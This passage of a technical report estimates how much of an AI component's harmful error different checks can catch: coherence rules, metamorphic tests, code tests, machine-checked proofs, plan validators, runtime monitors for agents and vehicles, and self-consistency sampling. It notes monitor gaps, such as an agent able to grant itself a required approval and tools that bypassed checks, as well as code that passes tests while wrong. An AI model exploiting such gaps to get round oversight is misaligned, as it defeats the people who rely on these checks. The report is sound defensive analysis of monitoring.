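Andrews and Sarkar found the same tendency in 15 models that forecast stock returns. They asked for each probability in a separate session, so that a model couldn't subtract its last answer from 1. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges of returns, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 for the combined range. Average incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, but Brier scores varied only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The models' rankings by incoherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

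These correlations compare whole models, so they can help a team choose a forecaster, but they don't show what share of bad forecasts a check would flag. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached an incoherence of 1 percentage point on only 6 of 100 stock-days. A check with that threshold would have flagged none of the other 94, however wrong the forecasts were.

The rule also becomes less useful once developers train or adjust a model to obey it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

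### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation specifies how, if at all, a component's output must change between two runs when its input changes in a known way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. If a tester replaces a word with a synonym, the label should stay the same. The tester can check this without knowing the correct label for either version.

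Some relations specify only the direction in which an output may change. For example, a longer criminal record shouldn't help a defendant get bail, whatever the right decision is. Fluri and colleagues found that an AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. They also found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules of chess.

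*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from the research literature and uses 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on three models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later article from the same group, reports that the models broke a relation in 18% of the tests on average, and in up to 80% for some relations. These violation rates do not measure coverage, because the tests do not show how many wrong answers obeyed every relation.

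Some violations are false alarms. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" are synonyms, but a "cheap hotel" may be a complaint, so a model that changes its label when one word replaces the other may be right. A violation also doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong, just as a disagreement between a camera and a lidar doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

The workshop could rephrase each fault report and require the assistant to give the same procedure for both versions. This would catch an answer that depends on the wording. It would miss the error on the sinking pedal if the assistant confuses the two brake faults in every wording.

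A relation that requires the answer to change could work better. The software could add a sentence to the report: "We bled the brake lines yesterday and the pedal still sinks." If the assistant still recommends bleeding the lines, it has ignored decisive evidence, and the software can withhold its original answer as well. But this check depends on the knowledge of somebody who understands brakes, who has to write this relation and a separate one for every pair of faults that the assistant might confuse.

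### Tests on generated code

Unlike most text, code can be run, so tests can catch errors in a language model's code before anyone uses it. Some failures, such as crashes, are visible in any program, but recognising others requires knowing what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website can apply a discount twice without producing an error message.

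Developers write tests to cover these cases, and each test checks the result for one input. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a wrong fix for Django, a web framework, that passes every existing test. The fix changes the function `escape()`, whose direct output the tests check. It omits a necessary change to `urlize()`, which comes later in the same code path and which no test exercises.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects that developers of coding models use as a benchmark. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes tests the model hasn't seen. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote mathematical specifications for all 500 issues and used them to recheck patches by Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that had passed every test were wrong on some input.

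These results allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong patches that the tests catch. Of every 100 patches the model wrote unaided, 15 failed the tests and about 21 passed although they were wrong. If the 15 really were wrong, the tests caught 15 of 36 wrong patches, or about 40%. The share may well be lower in ordinary use, because developers wrote these tests together with the correct fix, and a team that asks a model to repair a new bug has only the old tests. On the other hand, some inputs that break a patch may never occur in practice, so the tests could catch a larger share of harmful errors.

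More tests catch more errors. The method in *SWE-ABS* (2026) first adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests, and writes new tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%.

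Stricter tests can also reject good code. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference patch, so a different but valid solution could have failed. The team revised or removed those tests. An analyst who treats a test suite's rejections as evidence that it works should also check a sample of the rejected patches by hand, because some may be valid.

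### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification can show that a program has a property for every input, whereas a test covers only one. Someone states the property in a mathematical language, a person or a model writes a proof that the program has it, and a small, trusted checker verifies every step. Even an unreliable language model can write the proof, because the checker accepts only valid ones.

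Formal software verification took years of expert work until recently, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the expected outcomes of these tests into properties to prove about the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof system checked them.

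The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the test programs call the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, each program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They assume a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget, and a model of Linux on one type of processor.

Within these limits, no crash is possible. Fuzz testing can't guarantee this because there are too many inputs to test. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project. But an image library could swap red and blue in every picture without ever crashing, and it would still satisfy the property. Ruling out that error requires proving a property of the output. OpenNET mentions one such proof,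 that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its data format.

Even a valid proof about a program depends on parts that it doesn't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another implementation of zlib, verified in the proof system Lean. Testing the program with generated inputs revealed a buffer overflow, a serious memory error, in the Lean runtime that the program runs on.

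More often, the weak point is the specification, the written statement of what the program should do. One issue that Ma and colleagues use concerns a plotting library that cut off parts of a graph. Their specification requires every point to lie inside the box that frames the graph, and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification, and a program that drew the graph tiny in one corner could be proved to meet it.

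Only 56% of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for itself survived an audit, and the usual fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. A model that wrote its own specification and proved its code against it solved no more issues than a model that did neither. When the model was given a correct specification, the share of issues it solved rose from 85% to 95%. This fits the first condition for credit. If the component under test also writes the rule, the same misunderstanding can enter both the code and the specification, and the proof will still succeed.

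*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to express in formal language the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

A missing proof is weaker evidence than a valid one. Anthropic published specifications for some programs it could not prove correct, and those programs may be faulty or merely hard to prove. A team that blocks all unproved code has to count any correct programs it blocks as false alarms.

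### What this means for recommenders and credit scorers

The strength of a rule sets how much of its own territory a check can cover, but an analyst also has to ask how much of the harm lies there. If harmful errors fall into failure modes $i$, the coverage of a set of checks is

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_i w_i \, b_i \, d_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of harmful errors that belong to mode $i$, $b_i$ is the share of those that break a rule, and $d_i$ is the share of the violations that the checks flag in time. Better software can raise $d_i$ to 1 at most. Coverage can therefore never exceed $\sum w_i b_i$, the share of harmful errors that break a rule at all.

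Credit scoring shows how low this limit can be. Imagine a lender whose learned model reads loan applications and scores the applicants, and suppose that an audit finds 100 harmful errors:

| Failure mode | Harmful errors | Rule | Errors that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score missing or off the scale | 4 | Schema | 4 |
| Income misread from payslips | 10 | Monthly pay adds up to the annual figure | 8 |
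| Existing debt weighted wrongly | 16 | More debt must not improve the score | 12 |
| Believable score, wrong for this applicant | 70 | None | 0 |

Even perfect checks would catch only 24 of the 100 errors, and DGUV's classes treat 24% coverage as no coverage. The lender should still run the checks, because they take little effort and 24 errors are worth stopping, but they hardly change the detection rating for the component as a whole. If an FMEA lists each failure mode in a separate row, the first row could get a good detection rating while the last keeps the worst one.

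The lender could test for discrimination by adding a relation that requires the score to stay the same when only the applicant's sex changes. This would detect a model that uses sex directly, but not one that instead penalises an occupation in which most workers are women.

Recommenders have even fewer rules, because a poor recommendation is usually a matter of taste. The recommended item must exist, be in stock and be legal to sell to the customer, but almost any bad suggestion meets these requirements. For some recommenders, though, a rule can describe the main harm. Suppose an online pharmacy's recommender is dangerous mainly when it suggests a painkiller that reacts badly with a medicine the customer already takes. A simple lookup in pharmacologists' tables of such interactions could catch most of these errors. This check would deserve far more credit than the lender's three checks together,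 if the tables are complete and the pharmacy knows what else the customer takes.

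## Checking plans and trajectories

A planner chooses actions, such as a car's path or the steps of a repair. Some parts of its output obey rules as strict as those for a car's motion, while others are as unconstrained as the lender's believable but wrong credit scores. An analyst should rate these parts separately.

A trajectory gives a vehicle's position at each moment. It must stay within physical limits on acceleration and curvature and keep a safe distance from other objects. A symbolic plan is a list of named actions, such as "drain the reservoir". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Software can test a plan against both. Every plan also depends on a goal and a world model, the planner's description of the current situation and of what each action does. Physical and logical checks cannot establish whether the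 goal is right or the world model is accurate.

### Trajectories and distance rules

A trajectory check calculates what the vehicle would have to do to follow the path. A car that takes a bend of radius $r$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$. If a planner proposes a bend of 20-metre radius at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car would need 11.25 m/s². Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can provide only about 8 or 9 m/s², so the check rejects the path. The check works however the planner was trained, but it misses most dangerous trajectories because the car can easily follow them, as with a smooth path that passes through a pedestrian.

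The check must therefore also compare the path with the objects that the perception system has found. A simple distance rule requires a gap long enough for the car to stop without a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the car behind covers 15 metres in the half second before it reacts. It then brakes at 6 m/s² and needs another 75 metres to stop, while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 56. The gap must be at least 15 + 75 − 56 = 34 metres.

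Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more general set of rules of this type. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes it as a framework that assigns road users responsibility for safety manoeuvres, so that no accident occurs if everyone meets their responsibilities. The guarantee fails if another driver breaks the rules. It also depends on perception, since the software can't keep a safe distance from a pedestrian the detector missed.

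### Simple checkers that can override a planner

Runtime assurance lets a simple, trusted component overrule a complex one. Chow and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, whose main controller handles a wide range of conditions efficiently. A second controller, based on the older and simpler control laws of the 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The Simplex architecture is a general form of this idea. Engineers define a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The simple controller takes over at the edge of the recovery region. For example, if a car approaches a wall at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s², that edge is 75 metres from the wall. The complex planner can be a neural network that nobody can verify, because safety depends only on the simple controller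 and the mechanism that switches between the two.

The switch also has to locate obstacles, which is harder in a car than in an aircraft. Chow and colleagues require a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), honest (it intervenes only when necessary, so its false alarm rate is low) and sound (it keeps the car safe in a wide range of conditions, so its coverage is high). They argue that a conventional monitor can't meet all three requirements. Automatic emergency braking may act too late, so it is not sound. RSS can be honest and sound, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify. A simpler monitor with its own lidar processing might brake for snowflakes or, if its designers tune it to ignore them, miss a motorcycle.

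Certified control, which an MIT-led team proposed in 2020, requires the planner to send a monitor evidence that its proposed action is safe. This certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the planner can't fabricate them. To justify driving straight ahead, the planner submits lidar points beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points span the whole lane and leave no large gaps.

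The planner must decide which points are snow, which is hard, whereas the monitor only has to measure gaps. In the team's test on a model car, the monitor had 82 lines of code and the part of the controller that built the certificate had 2,231. The monitor let the car drive through confetti that stood in for snow. When the team made the controller wrongly discard the points on thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate because it had a gap.

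The strength of the evidence depends on the test the monitor applies. With one setting, the lidar certificate rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. That would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

Certificates for lane markings are even weaker, because the markings are a social convention. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. It rejected the lines inferred from an image in which a Tesla almost hit a concrete barrier, but it also rejected a real lane whose paint had faded. There were too few tests to estimate coverage for either certificate.

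### How a plan validator works

Planning researchers usually write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and another lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A plan validator then simulates the plan:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. For each action in turn, test whether its preconditions are true in the current state. If one is false, reject the plan.
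3. If they are all true, apply the action's effects to get the next state.
4. After the last action, test whether the goal is true. If it isn't, reject the plan.

The executor in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) works in this way, after first checking that it can read each action.

Suppose the workshop's assistant writes a plan to replace the van's worn master cylinder. At the start, the fluid reservoir is full, the old cylinder is in place and a new one is in stock. The goal is to have the new cylinder in place and no air in the brake lines. In simplified form, the validator's run looks like this:

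| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drain the reservoir | Reservoir full | True; reservoir now empty |
| 2 | Remove the old cylinder | Old cylinder in place, reservoir empty | Both true; mounting now free |
| 3 | Fit the new cylinder | New cylinder in stock, mounting free | Both true; new cylinder in place, air in the lines |
| 4 | Bleed the lines | A cylinder in place, reservoir full | Second is false; plan rejected |

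A person might overlook this error, because bleeding the lines is the right way to finish the job. The validator rejects the plan because step 1 emptied the reservoir and no later step refilled it. If the assistant adds "fill the reservoir" before step 4, the plan passes.

A correct validator catches every plan that breaks the written rules and never rejects one that obeys them. According to *LeanPlan* (2026), a team formally verified a plan validator in 2018 using the proof system Isabelle/HOL. But the guarantee covers only the files the validator receives.

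### Valid plans that are still wrong

The assistant could misread the report of a sinking pedal as a sign of air in the lines. It then records air in the lines in the initial state and sets "no air in the lines" as the goal. The plan's only step is to bleed the lines. A cylinder is in place, the reservoir is full and the step achieves the stated goal, so the validator accepts the plan. The van leaves with a worn master cylinder, which the check was meant to prevent.

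The initial state can also be wrong even when the goal is right. Suppose the assistant reads the fluid level from a photo and mistakes a stain on the plastic for fluid. It records the nearly empty reservoir as full, and the validator approves a plan that will draw air into the lines. The description of the actions can be wrong too. If it omits the requirement that the reservoir be full for bleeding, the faulty four-step plan would pass.

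A planner can detect some of these errors from the files. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which concerns robots that learn tasks from demonstrations, passes each generated problem to a conventional planner. If the planner finds no plan, the files contain an error. If it returns an empty plan, the goal was already true at the start, so the initial state or the goal is probably wrong. This second test would catch the assistant's mistake if the assistant had set "no air in the lines" as the goal but recorded the lines as already free of air in the initial state.

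Other errors show up only in a comparison with the world or the original request. PDDL-ART has a vision-language model compare the stated initial state with the first camera frame. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) gives an auditing model the request and the formal problem, and instructs it to reject a valid problem that seems to describe a weaker task than the one requested. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) executes actions under the generated rules and compares the results with those of a second model that simulates the scene. These comparisons target such errors, but they lack the validator's guarantee because the learned model doing the checking may misread the same photo or request.

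### Language models with external validators

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed pairing a language model with external critics. The model writes a plan, the critics test it, and the model receives their objections and tries again. Only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote unaided were executable and reached the goal. With the validator VAL as critic, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds on block-stacking tasks and to 70% on package-transport tasks. It reached only about 10% when misleading names disguised the block tasks, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan.

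Language models have since become strong planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new tasks, some needing hundreds of steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and the older GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced meaningful names, Gemini still solved 231. The team checked every plan with VAL and discarded those that failed.

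A validator's coverage, the share of harmful plans it catches, can fall when the planning model improves. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful plans, 80 with a broken precondition, which the validator catches, and 20 with a misread goal, which it misses. Coverage is 80%. If a better model breaks only 10 preconditions but still misreads 20 goals, coverage falls to 33%, even though the model produces far fewer harmful plans and the validator hasn't changed. The tests by Corrêa and colleagues don't measure how often models misread goals, because each model received its goal in a formal file.

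A model that writes the formal file itself can introduce such errors. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on puzzles in which a player pushes one box along a straight corridor. Unaided, the models did much worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. In a second set-up, the model described the puzzle in PDDL and passed it to a conventional planner to solve. The model got feedback from a parser on whether its description was well formed, but not on whether the corridor had the right length. The overall improvement was modest, even though conventional planners solve such puzzles easily.

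### Rules for sequences of actions

Many agents have no complete model of the world but must follow a written policy. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns the policies for simulated airline and retail agents into logical rules. One rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only if an earlier call confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. The rule covers the order of the two calls and requires both to concern the same reservation, which a schema check can't do because it covers only one tool call.

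The language model writes its plan as a graph with a condition on each branch, and a program verifier tests every path through the graph before the agent acts. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that checks the age of a booking but not whether any of its flights have been flown. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a runtime monitor also tests each call while the agent works. In an airline test with GPT-5.4 mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations and verified plans led to 12. The runtime monitor reduced the number to zero.

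Across 207 tasks and four models, the full system had no rule violations. The design nearly guarantees this, since the monitor blocks any call that breaks the rules used for scoring. The team had also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Runs could still fail without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks, but only 18.6% of a set of long file and document tasks.

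The results for Opus without a guardrail can be used to estimate how many failures a perfect rule monitor could flag. The model failed 24 of the 50 airline tasks and broke a rule in 9 of them, so coverage could be at most 38%. The same calculation gives 23% for the retail tasks and 50% for the file tasks, all below DGUV's 60% minimum. Some of these failures may be harmless, for instance when the agent gives up. But an agent can also harm a customer without breaking the rule, for instance by cancelling the wrong reservation after correctly confirming that nobody has flown on it.

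### Predicting a violation

Some rules need an early warning because once an agent breaks them, it is too late to react. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of a future violation. Experts first define the unsafe states, such as a stove left on while a household robot has been out of the kitchen too long. The software then reduces recorded runs to a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often one combination follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses it to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

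Suppose a robot is in a kitchen with the stove on, and at each step it has a 20% chance of switching the stove off, a 5% chance of leaving, and a 75% chance of staying without switching it off. The probability that it leaves before switching the stove off is 5/(20 + 5), or 20%. If a robot that leaves has a 40% chance of not returning in time to switch the stove off, the risk is 8% while it is in the kitchen and 40% once it has left. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying safe would intervene as soon as the robot left.

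Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. The last two columns below are rough estimates from the drop in each figure when the monitor stopped risky runs:

| Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Implied coverage | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
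| 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, mostly because it stopped nearly all runs. The monitor worked better when it warned the agent about the risk and let it reconsider. With this approach, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% completed the task.

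The same trade-off appeared in seven driving scenarios with the Apollo software. At one setting, the monitor always warned before the violation, in one case 38.66 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe drive. At the only tested setting without false alarms, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than a second ahead, and a warning a third of a second before a collision is hardly in time.

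The estimates also rest on only 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. Wang and colleagues calculate that, in driving, even the weaker of their statistical guarantees requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Because the counts describe the agent's past behaviour, a team that replaces the underlying model would have to collect them again.

### Checking the monitor with a second engine

A monitor can itself contain errors. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) examined this for a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations. The agent's rules cover where aircraft and patient records may go, which approvals must come first, and what documents contain. One rule forbids an aircraft carrying ammunition from crossing the front line under a protective medical marking. No single action breaks this rule. A monitor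 that checked each action separately missed six of nine planned violations and refused three of nine legitimate missions.

The full monitor stopped all nine violations and refused no legitimate mission. In a larger test, a scripted planner without access to the rules carried out 400 simulated missions. Violations fell from 77% to zero, again measured by the rules the monitor enforced. Successful deliveries of patient records fell from 100% to 85%, because in the abandoned missions the planner could not reach any permitted facility.

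These results depend on every relevant action passing through the monitor. An audit found that some tools could produce a restricted effect without a check, and that the agent could grant itself an approval that the rules required from someone else. The rules themselves were sound, so the team fixed the gaps in the surrounding software and repeated the tests.

To test their monitor, which checks timing and order, Kekatos and colleagues gave the same rules to MonPoly, an independent monitoring engine. Both flagged the same six violations over 32 points in time. A second engine, DejaVu, received a version of the rules without time limits and flagged five of the six. It missed a launch that had all its approvals but came too late for an urgent casualty.

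This agreement is good evidence that the team programmed these rules correctly, at least for the tested cases. It didn't reveal a mistake elsewhere in the monitor, which looked up the same approval in two inconsistent ways. Randomly varied missions exposed the mistake when the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type. The engines agreed equally well before and after the repair because the original missions never included such a request.

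Agreement between engines also cannot show that the rules themselves are right. The rules require evacuation of an urgent casualty within an hour, a limit that Kekatos and colleagues describe as an adjustable setting rather than validated doctrine. If the correct limit were 45 minutes, both engines would wrongly approve a launch after 50 minutes.

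## Asking the same model again

Someone has to write each of the rules described so far, and many wrong answers break none of them. A self-consistency check, which needs no such rules, asks the same model the same question several times and flags the answer if the replies disagree.

The replies can differ because the software draws each piece of text at random, using probabilities the model computes for every possible next piece. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely piece. At zero, the software always takes the most likely piece, and the answer hardly changes between runs. At higher temperatures, a model that gives two answers similar probabilities will switch between them, which suggests that it has no strong basis for either.

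### Sampling, grouping and scoring

The check has four steps:

1. Put the question to the model $K$ times at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "bleed the brakes" and "remove the air from the brake lines" count as the same answer. A common test is whether each answer implies the other, which a smaller language model can judge.
3. Score how widely the answers spread over the groups.
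4. Raise a flag if the score exceeds a threshold.

A widely used score is semantic entropy. In its simplest form it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the answers in group $i$. Suppose the workshop puts the report of the sinking pedal to the maintenance assistant ten times. Seven answers say to bleed the brake lines, two say to replace the master cylinder and one says to replace a brake hose. Then

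$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the only share is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

The choice of threshold trades coverage against false alarms. Suppose the workshop runs the check on 2,000 old fault reports, of which the assistant gets 100 wrong:

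| Split of the ten answers | Entropy (nats) | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 45 | 1,600 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.33 | 10 | 180 |
| 7 / 2 / 1 | 0.80 | 20 | 90 |
| 4 / 3 / 2 / 1 | 1.28 | 25 | 30 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags 45 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones, which gives a coverage of 45% and a false alarm rate of 6%. Flagging any disagreement raises coverage to 55% and the false alarm rate to 16%. No threshold can raise coverage above 55% without flagging every answer, because the remaining 45 wrong answers score zero, as do 1,600 of the right ones.

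The grouping step can also go wrong. Grouping that is too coarse merges "bleed the front brakes" with "bleed the rear brakes" and hides a real disagreement, while grouping that is too fine treats two wordings of one procedure as a disagreement and raises a false alarm. The assistant's answers contain procedure numbers, so the workshop can compare those. In free text, the result depends heavily on the grouping method. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions. All ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions with a method based on shared word pairs, and for 79% with one based on numerical representations of meaning.

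### From majority votes to semantic entropy

Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) had a model work through each problem up to 40 times and took the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the model was right more often when more of its samples agreed, so agreement could serve as a measure of confidence.

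In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) detected errors by checking whether a model's outputs agreed with each other. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies and drew 20 further versions of each. They treated a sentence as suspect if the other versions didn't support it. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so ranking them at random would have given an average precision of about 73%. Their best variant reached 93%.

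*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) brought semantic entropy to a wide audience. It reports results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that counted every wording as a separate answer.

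The models in all three experiments are long out of date, but the method's stated scope still applies. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to catch wrong answers that are arbitrary and change with irrelevant details, such as the random draw. They explicitly excluded answers that a model gets consistently wrong because of what it learned in training.

### The ceiling

Repeated samples from a language model are separate random draws, but they all come from the same weights and so from the same training data. A mistake in that data can affect every sample, which makes it a common-cause failure. Similarly, averaging ten readings from a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high removes most of the random noise but leaves the two-degree error. Asking the same model again therefore does badly on the third condition for credit, that a check should not share the component's causes of failure.

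More samples help only with some errors. Suppose the assistant has given a wrong answer and each new sample repeats it with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $K$ new samples differs is $1 - q^K$:

| Chance that a new sample repeats the error | Disagreement within 10 samples | Disagreement within 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
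| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

The same formula applies to right answers, so extra samples also raise the false alarm rate. In Liu's experiment, all samples agreed on 46% of questions with three samples, and this share fell only to 40% with ten. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered it from 62% to 38%.

An error is stable if the model repeats it when asked again, and unstable otherwise. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested for stability by taking a model's answer at temperature zero and drawing 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as stable if all 16 had the same meaning. The test does not separate the two kinds of error perfectly, since an error that the model repeats 95% of the time would pass as stable in 46% of such tests.

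If $s$ is the share of harmful wrong answers that are stable, and the check flags a share $d$ of the unstable ones, then

$$\text{coverage} = (1 - s)\,d \leq 1 - s$$

Even a perfect check of this type can reach DGUV's 60% minimum only if at most 40% of the harmful errors are stable, and the 90% class only if at most 10% are.

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy separately on unstable and stable errors, with four open models and two sets of quiz and science questions. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for unstable errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 for stable ones. In six of the eight tests on stable errors it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. This happens because stable errors have entropy close to zero while some right answers vary, so right answers look more suspicious on average.

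An overall AUROC can hide this. For Qwen2.5-7B on the quiz questions, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on unstable errors and 0.45 on stable ones. If 30% of the errors were stable, the overall AUROC would be about 0.77. That looks good in a data sheet, but no threshold could raise coverage above 70%.

The ceiling applies to comparisons between samples, and the model may contain other evidence of an error. Tan and colleagues also asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score, which had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on stable errors. A small network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set. This fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when they came from different sets. The network also needs access to the model's internals, which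 many commercial suppliers don't give.

### How many errors are stable

The ceiling depends on a share that differs between tasks. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when only the prompt changes. They shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and the worked examples before each question for TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions. They tested 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, OPT, Pythia and Bloom.

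On Med-HALT, five of the six largest models from each family gave different answers to between 50% and 61% of the questions when the prompt changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct did so for 31%. Overall accuracy barely changed because about as many answers became right as became wrong, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed these differences.

One medical question described a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain who had been tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct both chose a wrong treatment. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would have marked both models wrong, but a self-consistency check could have caught only Llama3-8B's error.

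These results allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. Assume, generously, that every question whose answer changed was one the model had got wrong, and that a check flagged all of them:

| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers | Answers that changed with the prompt | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 61% | 17% | 28% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 67% | 22% | 33% |
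| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Med-HALT | 65% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat, Med-HALT | 65% | 61% | 93% |

The real ceilings are lower, because some of the answers that changed were right under the original prompt. TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for this check. It uses questions that many people get wrong, and models that learn from people's writing tend to repeat the same myths. On Med-HALT, many of the older models were mostly guessing, and guesses are easy to catch by asking again. The maintenance assistant could resemble either case. If its answers switch between two brake procedures, the check may work well, but if its training reports describe worn cylinders and trapped air in the same words, it will probably repeat the same mistake.

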